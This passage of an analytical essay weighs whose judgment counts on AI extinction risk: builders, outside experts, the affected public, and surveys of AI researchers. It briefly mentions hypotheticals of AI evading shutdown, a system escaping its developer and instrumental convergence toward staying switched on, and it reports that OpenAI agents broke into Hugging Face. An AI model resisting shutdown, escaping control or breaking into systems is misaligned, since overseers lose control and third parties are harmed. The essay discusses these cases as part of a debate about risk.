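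Russell says that the most common response he hears from AI researchers is that we could always switch the machine off. He replies that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that. He may be right, but his reply assumes a machine already far more capable than its operators. Whether a less capable machine gets switched off depends a lot on how many copies are running, who is watching them, and whether anyone at the company dares to turn off a product that customers rely on. Builders know a good deal about the copies and the monitoring, but someone who has studied industrial accidents may know more about whether a company would shut down its product.

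Economists can offer insights about deployment that many builders lack. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander describes the economics of AI as a field full of smart people shouting that new technology spreads slowly. He gives a 50% chance that human-level AI would take less than ten years to spread through society, and a 25% chance that it would take less than three. Slow adoption would give legislatures time to act, but it would help much less if a dangerous system escaped its developer before anyone had bought it.

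Some invented numbers show why the split matters. If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the chance that all five are true is the product of their probabilities. Someone who gives the first premise 90% and each of the others 50% gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.6%. Someone else who gives the same probabilities to the first three premises, which are about the machines, but 10% to each of the last two gets about 0.2%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 25, and training a model would not help settle the disagreement.

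A builder could produce the same drop alone by showing that the chance of unintended goals is 2% rather than 50%. With good evidence, technical knowledge could therefore be enough to dismiss this route to extinction, but it could never be enough to establish it, because that takes all five premises. Even if the builder dismissed this route, others would remain, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus. The multiplied probability is also somewhat suspect, since anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. The method is much better for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the risk.

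### Rutherford's moonshine

Dafoe and Russell also gave an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, by their account, Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split others.

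Rutherford had better reasons than the story suggests. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the report in The Times. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he said that a single reaction might release more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average the method would not yield energy. He was right about that method, but wrong to add that anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, because this also dismissed methods that nobody had tried. Brooks did something similar in 2017 when he generalized from the limits of the programs he knew to the prospects of the whole field.

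According to the same post, the historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and deliberately played the idea down because he dreaded the weapon. Such a motive is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, the public learned nothing about Rutherford's beliefs from his statement.

Szilard is a poor example of an outsider correcting an expert, because he was one physicist correcting another. He had studied physics in Berlin, where he got to know Albert Einstein, and in 1933 he was working as a medical physicist at a London hospital, as Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard*. The 24-hour interval is also doubtful. American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* (2013) also dates the idea to September 12, but BBC's *A Point of View* (2013) puts it in early October, about two weeks after the newspaper report. Szilard recalls in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*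 that he did not see at the time how to find an element that would behave as he needed. Nobody discovered that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938, so a physicist would not have been foolish to dismiss his plan in 1934.

The novelist H. G. Wells is a better candidate. His 1914 novel *The World Set Free* featured atomic bombs. But Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) suggests that he took his inspiration from *The Interpretation of Radium*, a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Wells relied on an insider for the science and then imagined what people would do with it. We also remember the novel because atomic bombs were later built, and forget the many inventions in other novels that never were.

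A later episode illustrates the point better than the moonshine remark. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book on extinction risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi called them a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. He did not dispute Fermi's physics or his estimate, but he thought a 10 percent chance should worry Fermi more.

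### Trespassing in both directions

The main objection to this argument is that it seems to invite anyone to speak on any subject. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) gives the best-known version. Nathan Ballantyne, a philosopher at Fordham University, defines trespassers as people with expertise in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack it. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran studies and found that the doses did not have the effects he claimed.

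Trespassing is easy to spot when a chemist prescribes vitamins, but harder to spot with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. What killed the dinosaurs is one such question, because answering it takes geologists and climatologists as well as paleontologists. Whether AI could kill us is another. Philosophers who are very good at reasoning about goals but have little idea what training does to a neural network are trespassing when they answer that question. So is a builder who predicts mass unemployment knowing exactly what the software can do but nothing about how earlier waves of automation affected wages.

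The usual defense is that skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne doubts that they often do, and cites research on how badly people transfer what they have learned. In one study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems. He added correctly, but the numbers had no bearing on the captain's age. A theorist who treats a chatbot as a perfectly rational agent, because his theory covers such agents, may be making the same mistake, as may an engineer who extends a graph of test scores to predict the year when AI will have replaced office workers.

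Ballantyne also notes that trespassers usually have no track record in the new field, so neither they nor anyone else can tell how well they are doing. He compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz in the style of Oscar Peterson without having studied it, a claim best tested by asking him to play.

This is a serious objection to philosophers who are sure that AI will kill everyone, but it doesn't give the builders special authority on the question. Ballantyne's remedy is to learn the other field or become less confident, and that applies to LeCun's near-zero estimate of the risk as well as to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries between fields. That is a good question here, since builders who treat extinction as part of computer science are claiming a subject that, on Karnofsky's account,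 belongs to no field. But the same essay unfairly describes Ballantyne's paper as basically an argument that people should stay in their lane. Ballantyne thinks we must trespass to answer most important questions, and he doesn't object to people who look into another field without becoming sure of themselves.

Ballantyne suggests two ways to trespass well. One is to make conditional claims. A philosopher can say what would follow if training produced machines with fixed goals, and leave others to find out whether it does. The other is never to trespass alone. Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell, a computer scientist, are a fair example. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient than Ballantyne about when trespassing is justified, but they too require trespassers to know how and to whom they should defer. That is the difficult part on AI, because a philosopher who asks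 Hinton about machine learning will get a very different picture from one who asks LeCun.

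## The case that the affected public should decide and that industry voices get too much credit

People who want the affected public to decide make two separate claims. The first is that the public should decide how much danger from AI to accept, and for whose benefit, because the answer depends on what people value and can't be settled by understanding neural networks. The second is that people from the AI industry, whether frightened or enthusiastic, get to choose what everyone else argues about. The first claim doesn't depend on the second. A voter could completely trust Geoffrey Hinton's 10% estimate and still think that Congress, rather than Anthropic, should decide whether to run the risk.

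Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, made the case for letting the affected public decide in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* (2023). The British government was then recruiting technical experts for its Frontier AI Taskforce and preparing a summit on the most advanced AI systems. Vallor and Luger asked which of those experts had the training to say when a harm was "significant", or whose values an AI system should follow. The summit's plans left out systems that officials considered low risk, and they asked for whom the risk was low.

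They also argued that narrow expertise leads to factual mistakes. By their account, engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average man, and women died in cars at much higher rates as a result. This argument differs from the one about values because the engineers were missing facts about the people they were trying to protect.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern England, Wales and Scotland. British scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. On June 20 the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last about three weeks.

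That estimate would have been reasonable if the grass had stayed clean. Nisbet (2026) explains in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the caesium in a lamb falls by half about every 12 days. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000, and a lamb at that level would drop below the limit after about a week on clean grass. But the scientists were relying on studies of clay soil, which binds caesium so that plants can't take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing into the grass and back into the lambs. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it didn't lift the last restrictions until June 2012.

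Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, interviewed the Cumbrian farmers. His paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes an experiment in which scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in to see how much it helped. The farmers told them that these sheep were used to roaming open hills and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

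The farmers were right about sheep and about how a hill farm works, but it was scientists who discovered the mistake about caesium, over the next two years, as they tried to explain why the readings stayed high. Many farmers also wondered whether the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex. They had grounds for suspicion, since the site had suffered a serious fire in 1957 and its operators had been secretive about it, but their knowledge of sheep could not tell them where the caesium came from.

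Wynne's study is good evidence for asking nurses, teachers and warehouse workers about the AI systems they already live with. It gives much less support for relying on public opinion about extinction, because nobody has local knowledge of a superintelligence. The scientists in the study applied a model that worked on one kind of ground to another without checking, and that mistake seems more relevant to extinction. A builder who assumes that future systems will fail in the same ways as current ones may be making it, and so may a theorist who applies results about ideal agents to chatbots.

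Wynne thought the scientists lost the farmers' trust partly by sounding so certain. The farmers did come to trust some experts, and Nisbet singles out the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose staff lived nearby and were open about what they didn't know. The farmers also helped the monitoring teams measure their sheep and talked through the results with them, but they still distrusted the ministry in London.

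### What people mean by risk

In *Rating the Risks*, a study from the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked experts and three groups of lay people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups disagreed about nuclear power. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it as the riskiest, while members of the Active Club, a business and service club, ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power as much less risky than the lay groups did, but rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier.

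The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the lay scores followed it only loosely. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' scores almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought an accident was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. More than a quarter of the lay people expected at least 100,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year.

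A belief that an accident would kill 100,000 people is factual and may be wrong. But suppose one technology is certain to kill 1,000 people a year in scattered accidents, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million at once. The expected number of deaths is the same, so someone who counts annual deaths will call the two equally risky. Someone who much prefers the first technology hasn't made an arithmetic mistake. The experts who counted annual deaths had chosen what to count, even if it didn't feel like a choice to them.

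*The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) found the same disagreement decades later. The public still worried more than radiation experts about nuclear power and less about X-rays and radon gas. Slovic thought trust in the people who manage a technology was part of the reason. For AI, those people are mostly at a few companies, and others would bear most of the harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who named users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as most responsible for dealing with them.

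This is a good reason to give the public a say in how much risk companies may take, but a poor one for making the public manage that risk. One of the experts warned that giving responsibility to people with no power over the risk puts accountability in the wrong place. Airline passengers rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and the threat of lawsuits rather than inspecting engines themselves, and MIT describes the equivalents for AI as nascent or absent.

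### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, gave the best-known argument against letting public fear guide policy. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. For example, some people refuse to fly after a plane crash even though they admit the danger is tiny. Voters who picture human extinction from AI might likewise demand much the same laws whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%.

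Fear can also reinforce itself. People judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example, so heavy coverage of a danger makes it seem more probable, and people then demand more coverage and laws. Politicians can exploit this, whether or not they mean well. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern.

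But the same habit of mind can make people too calm. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently. Nobody can remember an extinction caused by AI, so his theory gives some reason to expect that people will worry about it too little, as well as too much. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, warn of harmful overreaction on the grounds that most terrible events have tiny probabilities. Most do, but the two sides disagree about whether an AI catastrophe does.

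Sunstein makes an exception in a footnote for cases where nobody can assign a probability, in which people might do well to focus on the worst case. So a frightened voter could agree with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that p(doom) estimates are guesses, and still use Sunstein's footnote to argue for strict rules. But the footnote doesn't settle much, because there is more than one worst case. A country that stops developing AI might lose medicines it would have discovered, or fall behind a hostile power.

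In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed giving more authority over risk to experts protected from politics. Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media, suggests something similar for AI, an independent international body modeled on a central bank. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, that people's beliefs about a danger partly express what they think of the activity and the kind of society it belongs to. People who think big companies have too much power, for example, tend to see their factories as dangerous, while admirers of private enterprise tend to see them as safe. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such beliefs as errors, and that experts' assessments of risk have cultural roots too.

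Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that this process itself results from people's limited rationality, partly because they pick up beliefs from those around them. He seems right that a belief can express a value and still be false. A man who expects AI to kill everyone because he hates Silicon Valley billionaires has a political view that a legislature should hear, but his hatred is not evidence for his forecast. The same is true of a man who thinks AI is safe because he admires those billionaires.

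It seems sensible for voters to say which outcomes they refuse to risk, and for what benefits, while specialists estimate the probabilities. But Slovic's ratings show that this division is hard to maintain, because the specialists also have to decide what to count. Kahan and his co-authors did not claim to have solved this problem, and they conceded in *Fear of Democracy* that the best defense of expert cost-benefit analysis might be that it keeps the law from becoming a bitter fight over whose vision of society wins.

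It is also unclear which public and which government should decide. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, supports strong regulation in principle but expects nothing sensible from the Trump administration, so he puts his hopes in local fights over data centers. He is writing about one administration he dislikes, but its supporters would face the same difficulty under the next one. People in Kenya or Peru, who would also die in an extinction, have no vote in US elections.

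### Who sets the terms

The fullest version of the claim about influence came after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Philip Ball argues in *Prospect* that the industry has spent years building a myth of brilliant men whose machines ordinary people can't understand, and that the public has learned to respond with awe. His example is *Newsnight*, where presenter Victoria Derbyshire answered Hinton's 10% estimate with "Wow. Oh my god." That is a natural response if you believe him, but the obvious next question was how he had got his number.

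Ball quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks journalists believe people in the industry, whether they promote AI or predict doom, and label everyone else a skeptic. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries about the effect on legislation. He says writing rules around "a future fantasy" means neglecting the technology people already have and the companies that control it.

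Ball's best example is the term "artificial general intelligence", which he says in practice covers the abilities that companies might be able to build and sell, and leaves out things like empathy. He is right that when newspapers report how close AGI is, they often use a standard written by the companies selling it. But the danger doesn't depend on the definition, because a system that can break into computer networks can do damage without having empathy.

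Researchers can partly test the claim that industry voices get too much credit by counting whom journalists quote. In a 2018 study of AI coverage in British news outlets, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. This supports the complaint for ordinary coverage in 2018, but it is weak evidence about September 2026, when the story was a warning rather than product news. Counting sources also doesn't measure how much readers believed them.

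In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio says people in policy meetings apologize before raising doubts about superintelligence and insist that they aren't really skeptics. He believes talk of extinction has persuaded lawmakers and journalists far more than the skeptical view has. He may well be right about the meetings, but his claim about lawmakers is harder to accept, because two months before he made it, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had declared the doomers wrong.

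Salvaggio also warns that belief in superintelligence makes people trust brittle software with jobs it can't do. That warning is useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. His view that the software is "hopelessly stupid" looks weaker after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack also makes it hard to separate present harms from future ones as neatly as Stilgoe does, since it was a real incident of roughly the type that people worried about loss of control had predicted.

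### Motives on every side

Critics of the industry often also suggest motives for what its people say. Besides the coming share sales, Bremmer points to the trouble Anthropic and OpenAI are having in financing and building data centers, which would make a slower pace convenient for them. Both motives are plausible. But people can say a company wants customers when it calls its product safe and investors when it calls it dangerous, so suggesting a motive doesn't help us judge which claim is true.

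Another suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Established firms may welcome a costly rule because it hurts their smaller rivals more. A $5 million safety audit would cost a company with $10 million in revenue half of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $20 billion only 0.025%. So when Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that the government license powerful AI models, many people assumed he wanted to keep competitors out. Readers can check this kind of suspicion against the text of a proposed rule. California's SB 1047, for example, had a cost threshold that exempted most small developers, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

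People who want few rules also have motives. Jensen Huang, who rejected Coxon's warning, sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies. Safety advocates depend on money too. Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the work on AI risk, and an organization that depends on such grants would find it awkward to say that AI is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky is selling a book about extinction, and Bender has co-written one called *The AI Con*. Disqualifying everyone with a motive would exclude almost everyone in the debate.

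A motive makes a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose an employee says that her company skipped a safety test, and a listener had thought there was a 10% chance of this. If she has nothing to gain, perhaps she would say it 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, and the listener should now put the chance at about 47%. If a rival firm is paying her, perhaps she would say it 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, and the listener should go up only to about 14%. These figures are made up, but they show that her word still counts for something.

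An argument is different because other people can check it without trusting whoever makes it. If the employee produces the test records, the rival's money matters only as a reason to check that the records are genuine. Andrew Ng's point about electric motors would be just as good or bad if a chip company had paid him to make it. Motives matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as what a company saw in its own unpublished tests, so the public has a strong reason to want evaluators who don't work for the company.

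### What a resignation shows

Giving something up has the opposite effect. If the employee would lose her job for speaking out, she might usually keep quiet even when the company had skipped the test, but she would hardly ever make the story up. Suppose she would speak 40% of the time if the company had skipped the test and 2% of the time if it hadn't. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the company had skipped it should then raise that to about 69%, a larger increase than for the witness with nothing at stake.

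That calculation works because she was in a position to know whether the test took place. Coxon gave up a well-paid job and promised to give away the value of his OpenAI shares, which is strong evidence that he believes what he says and some support for his account of what his colleagues believe. It does very little to show that their forecast is right, because sincere people often make bad forecasts. Karpf makes this point about all the alarmed insiders. He accepts that they are sincere and that their warnings are more than marketing, although he thinks they create marketing hype as a by-product, but he doesn't see why the rest of us should believe them. He also guessed that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety, which would make the sacrifice smaller.

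Karpf explains their agreement by saying that nearly all of them belong to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up online around essays by Yudkowsky and others about how to think clearly. He repeats a description of it as essentially a cult, which adds nothing to his argument. But the shared background matters, because agreement among ten people who got their views from the same essays is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached them independently. The Rationalist explanation doesn't cover Hinton, who came to the subject by another route. Karpf also says that these people don't want governments to regulate the industry, which is wrong about some of the most prominent of them. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and Coxon wants the decision taken away from the companies.

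Resignations also give a skewed picture of opinion inside the labs. A researcher who thinks AI will kill everyone can make the front page by quitting in protest, but researchers who think the danger is small have nothing to protest, so they keep working and get no coverage.

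## What AI researchers believe and how far they differ from the public

Surveys can show what AI researchers who rarely appear in the news believe. If most of them agreed about the danger, a reader who couldn't follow the technical arguments could reasonably defer to them. Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, which received 80 replies to one question about dates, couldn't establish such agreement. Much larger surveys have appeared since, but people cite them to support opposite conclusions. In one, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In another, half the researchers put the chance of extinction, or a similarly bad outcome, at 10% or more.

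### Gloomier, but about the same things

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey they ran from University College London in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers to an online archive, and analyzed 4,260 replies. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only about 5% of those emailed finished it. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

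Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When the Office for National Statistics asked the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. More than a third of the public did not believe AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

The two groups agreed much more about harms. From a list of ways AI might make life worse, both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They first differed in fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and the researchers put less social contact. People are more likely to agree when they choose from the same list than when they write their own answers. The samples also differed, since the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample was British. Still, these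 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public fears robots from films while scientists worry about real problems.

The gap in optimism is at least as wide in the United States. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024 and found that 56% expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, against 17% of American adults. Pew weighted its public sample to match the population, but it couldn't do the same for the experts because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. This problem affects every survey of AI researchers.

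Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a 2025 paper by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists (8% of those they contacted) and a sample of the public by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of scientists were simply positive. UCL's 87% would include someone who thinks AI's risks and benefits are both enormous and roughly equal, so some of the people in that figure are fairly worried.

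Public alarm about AI doesn't seem to come from people misunderstanding the technology and overestimating it, which is a common explanation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, cites a forecasting panel on which the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts. The experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median guess was 10%. But someone could expect little from AI at the office and still have an exaggerated idea of what a rogue system could do.

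### What worries them most

The 3% figure comes from an open question in the UCL survey, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, giving some answers two or three labels. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4%. More people, 5.4%, were most worried that the public misunderstands AI. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the AI safety movement's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

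Only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk, but this is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because no worry got as much as 11%. Energy use and environmental damage together got 2.7%, which doesn't mean the other 97% think data centers are harmless. The team also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, though people who fear extinction usually expect it to follow from a loss of control. The three categories add up to 8.4% at most, since one answer could have several labels, and some of those answers were probably about milder problems. Even counting all of them, more than nine in ten researchers named something else.

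Researchers' main worries depended partly on whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Just over half agreed that it is, and 5% of them were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, who were much more likely to worry about hype.

### What chance they give it

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, as Katja Grace and her colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question,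 with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the same month Jacob Coxon resigned. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

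The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points, so it is safer to say that researchers became somewhat more worried. A median can double when only a few people change their answers, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. If 49% of them say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%, and a few people switching from 5% to 10% would double it.

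The answers also depend on the wording. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the 2023 team as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the version. One version asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, twice that of the general question, which covers those catastrophes and all others. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a group with a settled opinion would not give a higher number for the narrower question.

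AI Impacts has found an even odder gap between the answers to two of its questions about dates. One is when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other is when every occupation will be fully automatable, which sounds like much the same thing.

| Survey round | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
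|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061. It hardly changed for six years, then moved more than a decade earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Experts should revise their forecasts when something surprises them, but the revision also means their earlier dates were not reliable. The 56-year gap between the two answers in 2024 is harder to justify. Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large.

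### Why both results can be right

UCL's open question captured what worries researchers most, while AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe is. The answers can differ because worry depends on how likely a problem is, how soon it will come, and whether the person can do anything about it. A homeowner might put the chance of her house burning down at 1% and still worry most about the leaking roof.

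The 2024 AI Impacts survey shows this within a single sample. Besides asking for probabilities, the team asked how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. As Portfolio reports, 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said it about powerful AI with badly set goals. So researchers who gave a median 10% chance of a permanent catastrophe ranked the dangers in roughly the order UCL found. UCL's 3% is therefore not evidence that researchers dismiss extinction, nor is AI Impacts' 10% evidence that extinction is their main worry.

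O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts should not have asked for the number at all. They point out that the group focuses on existential risk, and they object that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future. They think this approach shows very little about how much researchers disagree or how unsure they are, and excludes other ideas of what the risks are.

Grace had already defended the survey against earlier critics. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust and credible its methods are, and she partly blames the group's own terse write-up of the 2022 round. In 2023, the team compared response rates across different groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

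UCL's complaint about disagreement seems unfair. When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, it drew attention to how much individual researchers differed, and respondents could say in its questions about scenarios that they were more concerned about deepfakes than about doom. The complaint about uncertainty is much stronger, because a researcher who has studied the question for years and settled on 10% gives the same answer as one who has no idea and typed 10. As for motives, both teams have opinions about extinction risk, and Philip Ball quoted Jack Stilgoe, one of the UCL authors, against the doomsayers. Both teams published their wording so that readers could judge it.

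Neither team can rule out that the people who replied differ from the 90% or more who didn't. The Harvard study that cites AI Impacts' 2023 numbers shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. It asked a slightly altered version of the same question to people at a public event about existential risk from AI, before the event began, and their average answer was 50.5%. AI Impacts' sample is far less skewed, but similar response rates among men and women, or professors and students, would not show whether worried people were more likely to reply.

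### Ten percent of what?

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute said on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel, that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey saw roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep developing it.

He had the number right, but the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Disempowerment would be terrible too, but people might live through it. A researcher who gives extinction a 2% chance and permanent disempowerment 8% would answer 10%, and so would one who gives extinction the whole 10%. AI Impacts did not ask people to separate the two, so we can't tell from its survey what chance the median researcher gives to AI killing us all, except that it should be no higher than their answer to the broader question.

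The question also didn't include Scher's condition that people go on developing AI. Respondents could allow for the possibility that governments would stop AI development in time, and those who did might have given a higher number if told to assume that development would continue. So although his paraphrase exaggerates the result in one way, it may understate it in this one.

Other "10%" figures refer to different outcomes. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) is about Evan Hubinger's estimate, which was only for extinction within ten years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports a chance of more than 10% of a "catastrophic" outcome for 18 of 24 risks. But a loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause, was enough to count as catastrophic.

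| Whose 10% | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (more than 10%) | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| AI Impacts' 2024 median | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No limit |
| The 272 experts (more than 10%, for 18 risks) | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025 to 2030 |

A reader who sees all three reported as "experts say 10%" will think they confirm each other. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion won't help. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models AI Impacts' question and got about the same answer, probably because the models had learned it from published polls.

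### Whether researchers know the arguments

Deferring to AI researchers about extinction makes more sense if they have thought about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to find out whether they had. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied.

In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, so agreeing with the first commits a respondent to little. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which is evidence against the claim that researchers see safety work as a burden. Field did not ask whether public alarm slows them down.

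He also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

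The people who knew these ideas least were also the least worried, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the link is weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else. Most of them were recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. Worry can also lead people to read about how AI might go wrong.

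Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. He had each respondent read a short passage, such as Stuart Russell's case for taking the danger seriously or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. If skeptics were skeptical only because they hadn't encountered the argument, reading Russell should have changed some of their minds. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages' effects were not statistically significant. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test, especially since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

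The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side can use Field's results to call the other ignorant.

### The certainty trough

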